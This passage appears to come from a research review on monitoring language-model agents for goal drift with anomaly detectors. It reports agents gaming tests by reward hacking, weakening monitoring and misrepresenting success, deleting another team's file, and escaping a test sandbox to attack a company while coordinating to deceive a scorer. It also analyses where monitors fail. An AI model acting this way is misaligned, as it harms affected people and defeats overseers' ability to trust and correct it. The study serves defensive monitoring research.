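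GPT-5's poor results in Yeh and colleagues' test are somewhat suspect. On both datasets, a step it flagged was less likely to be a labelled mistake than a step picked at random. The prompt asked for "likely error candidates" without explaining which kinds of mistake counted, whereas the annotators had detailed criteria and a list of the wrong claims in the answer. The model also had to answer with a step number, but the transcript didn't show step numbers, so it had to count the steps itself. For Who&When, the label marks the earliest mistake, but the prompt allowed candidates that weren't the earliest.

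The AUROC comparison was also uneven, because OAT scored every step while the prompted models returned only a short list of steps, which left all the others tied. Asking the prompted models to score each step would have been fairer.

F1 can also be misleading in Li and colleagues' comparison. A prompted Qwen3-4B labeled nearly every run unsafe and still had an F1 of 0.662, higher than GPT-5.2's 0.620. Scores for ranking unfinished runs are more informative. On that measure, GPT-5.2 scored 0.550 and TRACES scored 0.779 or 0.822, depending on the observer model. This supports training a monitor on the kind of run it will be used on.

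All of these prompted models are much weaker than the best models available in late 2026, so the gaps in accuracy may have narrowed or disappeared. The difference in speed is likely to last longer. Advani's monitor took 32 milliseconds per plan on a modest graphics card, while the commercial language models took between 557 and 735 milliseconds. For an agent that takes thousands of steps, checking each step with a small monitor is much more practical than repeatedly sending the growing transcript to a large model.

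Specialised monitors may learn the peculiarities of their training data. Liu and colleagues found that language models could often name the step with the planted error without identifying what was wrong with it, with scores of around 71.5 per cent. Planted errors may therefore occur in predictable places. Liu and colleagues also tested TrajAD on tasks in simulated physical environments after leaving all such tasks out of its training. It detected anomalous runs almost as well as a version trained on those tasks, with an F1 of 0.831 compared with 0.838, but its success rate at finding the exact step was 38 per cent, compared with 53 per cent.

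### Signatures and agent logs

Two searches of arXiv in late 2026 found no study that applied signatures to the logs of language-model agents. The closest work is *The Shape of a Program* (Ghanem and Finkbeiner, 2026), which uses log-signatures to identify which program produced an execution record. Programs in one of its three test languages control a simple robot on a grid, so each record is a sequence of grid states, much as an agent's log is a sequence of actions and responses.

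A trained network turns each state into a vector, the level-2 log-signature summarises the resulting path, and a transformer generates the program. The log-signature summarised the path better than an LSTM, a transformer or a Fourier transform in almost every setting, with the largest lead when training data was scarce. Going beyond level 2 did not consistently help. Both findings are promising for agents, because labelled agent runs are scarce and the number of terms quickly becomes too large at higher levels.

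In a language for editing lists, commands that shift several elements moved the path more than ten times as far as commands that change a single element, so the large movements dominated the log-signature. Ghanem and Finkbeiner rescaled every movement to the same length. An agent's activations could have the same problem if reading a long web page moves them much further than running a short command. Rescaling would stop the web page from dominating the signature, but it would also hide a step that was abnormal because of its size.

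The researchers also added a different fixed vector to the state at each step, so that a right turn followed by a left turn would not vanish from the signature. On two of the three languages, this worked better than the usual separate time channel.

Reconstructing a program is still very different from monitoring an agent. A program follows the same rules every time, whereas an agent can complete one task in many acceptable ways. The experiment also did not involve detecting abnormal runs. The clinic data of Liu, Ruan and colleagues would suit a first test on agents. It contains 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones, half of which use tool sequences that never occur in the normal runs. With 20 action counts, a signature up to level 2 has 421 terms, few enough to estimate how they normally vary from 1,300 runs. The signature would need to beat both simple tool counts and a table of permitted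 tool sequences like Praetor's, which already uses order and takes very little computation.

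## Why an unusual trajectory is not the same as a divergent goal

An anomaly detector measures how far a run departs from earlier runs, but whether the agent is pursuing the right goal depends on what the user asked for. A legitimate solution can look very unusual, and an agent can pursue the wrong goal through routine steps. A high anomaly score is therefore weak evidence of a divergent goal, although it can help people choose which runs to read.

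### Honest anomalies and routine cheating

In one experiment, following the rules was unusual. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, so agents could pass only by cheating, which meant tailoring their code to the test against the instructions. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too. A detector fitted to those runs would flag the few agents that obeyed the instructions.

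Conversely, a harmful run may contain only the steps that its task normally requires. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the safety company Gray Swan's public record of its tests on AI models. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Every good run of this task also deletes large files, so a path that tracked only deletions and megabytes would look normal. It would not record that another team needed the file.

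Sometimes a divergent run is also very unusual. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. An anomaly detector would probably catch behaviour like this, but so would counting messages.

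### Experiments on goal drift

In several experiments, researchers give an agent a goal, pressure it to abandon that goal, and measure how far its actions stray. Arike and colleagues had language models manage a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, they instructed the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each time step was one quarter, in which the agent could buy and sell stocks. The stocks that served one goal did not serve the other, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

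In the first test, the agent spent 30 quarters reading news of successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which directly told it to change its goal. In the second, it had to pursue a temporary goal for up to 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens), notice when it had met a stated condition, and return to its main goal for ten more quarters. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

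The drift score compares the share of the budget the agent invests in the right stocks with the share it invests in them when nobody is pressuring it. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the score is 0.2. A separate score measures the agent's failure to sell the stocks it bought for the temporary goal.

When the system prompt simply stated the goal, agents in the first test had drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 if told to maximise profits and 0.25 to 0.37 if told to minimise emissions. Telling agents that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly. In the second test, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of the temporary goal, even with the stronger wording, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. Agents were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

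Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, only GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had each newer model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

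Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation in which the agent had to put insured patients first, despite pressure to prioritise the sickest. They measured drift as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. A queue of four has six pairs, so two wrong pairs give a score of 0.33. Inheriting another agent's run had very different effects in the hospital and the stock market.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studies goal drift in realistic coding tasks, in which agents had to add features while obeying a constraint in the system prompt. It finds that drift probably depends on how well the constraint fits the model's values, on adversarial pressure, and on the context that builds up during the run.

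### Whether a path would show the drift

A path summary could show drift as a gradual change in the agent's purchases, but these experiments give little evidence that drift is gradual. Arike and colleagues' score is cumulative, so even an abrupt change looks gradual. Suppose an agent buys only the right stocks for ten quarters and only the wrong ones for the next twenty, with the same budget each quarter. If it buys only the right stocks when there is no pressure, its cumulative score is 0 at quarter 10, 0.33 at quarter 15, 0.5 at quarter 20 and 0.67 at quarter 30. Averaging over runs that switch at different times smooths the curve further.

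Menon and colleagues instead score the agent's holdings at each quarter, so the score can return to zero if the agent recovers. In one test, they rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters to give the agent the opposite goal. Models almost always followed one goal or the other perfectly, and mixtures were "exceedingly rare". The test measures the response to a new instruction, not spontaneous drift, but it suggests that a path may change direction once and abruptly rather than gradually.

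Mixtures did occur in other tests, where some models bought the right new stocks but kept the old ones, partly because the prompt was unclear. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal perfectly until the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. The same purchases could therefore be disobedience under a clear prompt or a reasonable reading of an unclear one, and a path of purchases doesn't include the prompt.

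Drift can also mean that the agent fails to change. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the agent's messages from the temporary phase with random text. Agents drifted more when there was more random text, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of their earlier messages. Filling the same space with a single repeated token had much less effect, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. The researchers call the evidence for copying suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant.

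A signature can reveal this failure if the detector compares the run with loyal runs of the same task. Suppose an agent makes one purchase per quarter, with channel 1 counting purchases for the temporary goal and channel 2 counting purchases for the main goal. A loyal agent makes 16 purchases for the temporary goal and then 10 for the main goal, so its path turns a corner and has a signed area of 16 × 10/2 = 80. An agent that never returns to its main goal moves in a straight line to (26, 0), with an area of zero. A detector that looks for changes within a run would flag the loyal agent. A detector trained on loyal runs could flag the drifting agent, because its path lacks the usual corner.

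### Activation directions as channels

Purchases reveal the agent's goal in this simulation because the researchers designed it that way. For most tasks, the model's activations may be a more promising source of evidence about the goal, if a few directions in them reflect the agent's character or aim.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, looked for such directions in three open models in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and averaged its activations for each. Between 4 and 19 principal components captured 70 per cent of the variation among the characters. They defined the assistant axis as the model's average activation when answering normally minus its average when playing a character. Measuring each response along this axis gives one number per turn.

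These channels are few enough for a signature to be practical. Five directions and a step counter would give 259 terms at truncation level 3, while full activation vectors give millions at level 2.

It is less clear that they would help identify an agent's goal. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models moved well away from the assistant end of this axis when users discussed emotional problems or AI consciousness, but stayed within the normal range in coding conversations. A coding agent might therefore barely move along the axis, whatever it was doing.

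The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position along this axis. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on that message than on the model's previous position. If the same is true of agents, a path along this axis would mostly record what the agent had just read, and a monitor would need to compare the movement with what that input normally causes.

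Position on the axis was somewhat related to harm. The further a model was from the assistant end in one turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer in the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Limiting how far activations moved along the axis reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent without making the models less capable, so the direction influences behaviour. However, "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel", even though both were about equally far from the assistant. An agent could also make an unauthorised payment while remaining a calm, professional assistant.

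Vaid measured something closer to an aim, using a probe in Llama-3.1-8B to detect the activations that appear when the prompt permits cheating on the tests. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (having explicit permission), agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted averaged 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without the label averaged 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so the label may have made little difference to the probe's output, but both groups were clearly above zero. A channel like this could help detect a kind of misbehaviour that the operator already expects. Neither study tested whether such channels can distinguish divergent runs from an agent's ordinary ones.

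### Cheating in the normal set

One-class detectors can also learn to treat cheating as normal when people choose the training runs by their outcomes, as Yeh and colleagues did for OAT. In Vaid's task, every run that passed all the tests had cheated, so a training set of successful runs would contain only cheats, and the honest runs would count as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, and choosing runs by outcome would exclude all of them.

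This may be an extreme case, but the problem also occurs in tasks without deliberate faults. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) checked 1,518 runs by 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1 per cent of the passing runs involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful runs. A team that trusted those audits could have wrongly accepted more than a third of its training data.

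If a third of the training runs use the same trick, contamination is far above the 5 per cent that made Cochrane and colleagues' detector much less accurate on two datasets. The one-class SVM can leave a chosen share of training runs outside its boundary, but this many similar runs look like a second normal way of working.

The amount of contamination in a set of unchecked runs depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports rates from 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates for individual models are imprecise. For example, the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

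Ordinary use seems to produce fewer serious cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 per cent of sessions and seriously misrepresented their success in 1.8 per cent. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 per cent.

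The same model can cheat at different rates in different settings. In Vaid's first experiment, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 per cent did after seeing an accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, the rate was lower, but 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) that saw a cheat in the record still cheated. So a company that checks a sample of solo runs and finds no cheating has learned little about how the same agent will behave in a team.

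### Rare misbehaviour and false alarms

Suppose a company has clean training data and a very good detector. Of 100,000 runs, 100 are divergent. The detector catches 90 per cent of them and raises false alarms on 1 per cent of the rest. That gives 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of alarms are correct. The table shows how this changes with other assumptions.

| Divergent runs in 100,000 | Share caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
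| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 100 | 9% | 1% | 9 | 999 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |

The first row assumes a better detector than any agent study has demonstrated. If the scores of divergent and ordinary runs follow bell curves of equal width, this row requires an AUROC of about 0.995. The third row corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, roughly what OAT achieved on the easier problem of ranking steps within failed runs. Gasteratos and colleagues' bound on missed anomalies also implies that a detector with a high threshold will miss most divergent runs when they closely resemble normal ones.

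The last row uses a misbehaviour rate close to those Zhang found in the public sessions. The same detector has much higher precision at that rate, so an operator needs an estimate of how common misbehaviour is before deciding what an alarm means.

A long-run average can also mislead, because misbehaviour may come in clusters. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Alarms might be mostly false for months and then mostly correct for one afternoon in one team.

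### When normal behaviour changes

A set of normal trajectories also goes out of date as new models and tools appear. Gray Swan lists four models dated between 12 and 18 November 2026, with cheating rates from 0.8 to 18.6 per cent. A new model might run the tests after every edit, or open twice as many files, while pursuing the same goal as the old one. A new tool can replace five familiar steps with one that is not in the set.

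Even a modest shift in scores can overwhelm the people who handle alarms. Suppose the scores of normal runs follow a bell curve and the threshold gives 1 per cent false alarms. If a new model raises the average score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to about 9 per cent, or roughly 9,200 false alarms in the example above. Even if the detector caught all 100 divergent runs, only about one alarm in ninety would be correct.

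Prompts can change how often agents misbehave and what form it takes. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after being told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated among agents that worked in teams with an empty record and were not told this. Kouremetis found that the strictest warning against cheating reduced it from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent overall, but four models cheated more, and the methods shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. A detector that had learned to spot suspicious searches would become less useful after such a warning.

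Refitting the detector to recent runs solves one problem, but it can also make bad behaviour count as normal. In Vaid's networks, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, so a detector refitted after every round would gradually have classified cheating as normal. It is safer to keep a separate normal set for each combination of model, tools and prompt, and to have people check the runs before adding them. But each set then needs its own held-out runs, at least 999 to test at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

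If a company also trains its model against the monitor, the model may learn to satisfy the monitor without giving up the behaviour.

### Choosing runs for closer review

A precision of 8 per cent is too low for stopping runs automatically, but it may be good enough for choosing which ones to review. In the first row of the table, reviewing all 1,089 flagged runs would reveal 90 divergent ones, while the same number of randomly chosen runs would contain about one. For this purpose, an anomaly score only has to rank divergent runs above most others, even if it cannot identify the agent's goal.

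The reviewer must judge the goal, which requires the user's request, the agent's permissions and the full transcript. Zhang used a language model for this, with a written procedure for deciding whether misbehaviour was present, whether the decision was close and how to tell if the case was severe. People reviewed the procedure and rewrote it where necessary. For unintentional drift, asking the agent what its goal is may also help. Arike and colleagues found that the goals agents stated at the end of a run agreed well with their drift scores. But an agent concealing its aim would have no reason to answer honestly.

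If a reviewer recognised 90 per cent of the divergent runs it received and wrongly judged 1 per cent of the ordinary ones to be divergent, the 1,089 flagged runs would yield 81 correct findings and about ten false alarms. This is optimistic, since the ordinary runs that reach the reviewer are the strangest ones and probably the hardest to judge. The reviewer also never sees the ten divergent runs that the detector missed.

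Measuring how many divergent runs the detector misses is difficult. Suppose the company reads 1,000 unflagged runs at random and finds nothing wrong. It can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of unflagged runs are divergent, which could still mean 300 runs. Testing the detector on known cases is more informative. The UK's AI Security Institute did this for a language-model monitor that labels both whole runs and single actions, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute used cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed, and it treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. For an anomaly detector, the known cases should include runs that diverge through routine steps, such as the one with the deleted file, because the detector is most likely to miss these.

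An operator also needs a reason to use a path method as the filter. AISI and Zhang both used language models to judge transcripts directly, and an operator who can do that for every run may not need a filter. If that is too slow or expensive, the operator should compare the path method with cheaper ways to rank runs, including run length, tool counts and pooled probes. The fair test is how many divergent runs each method ranks among the thousand that reviewers have time to read.
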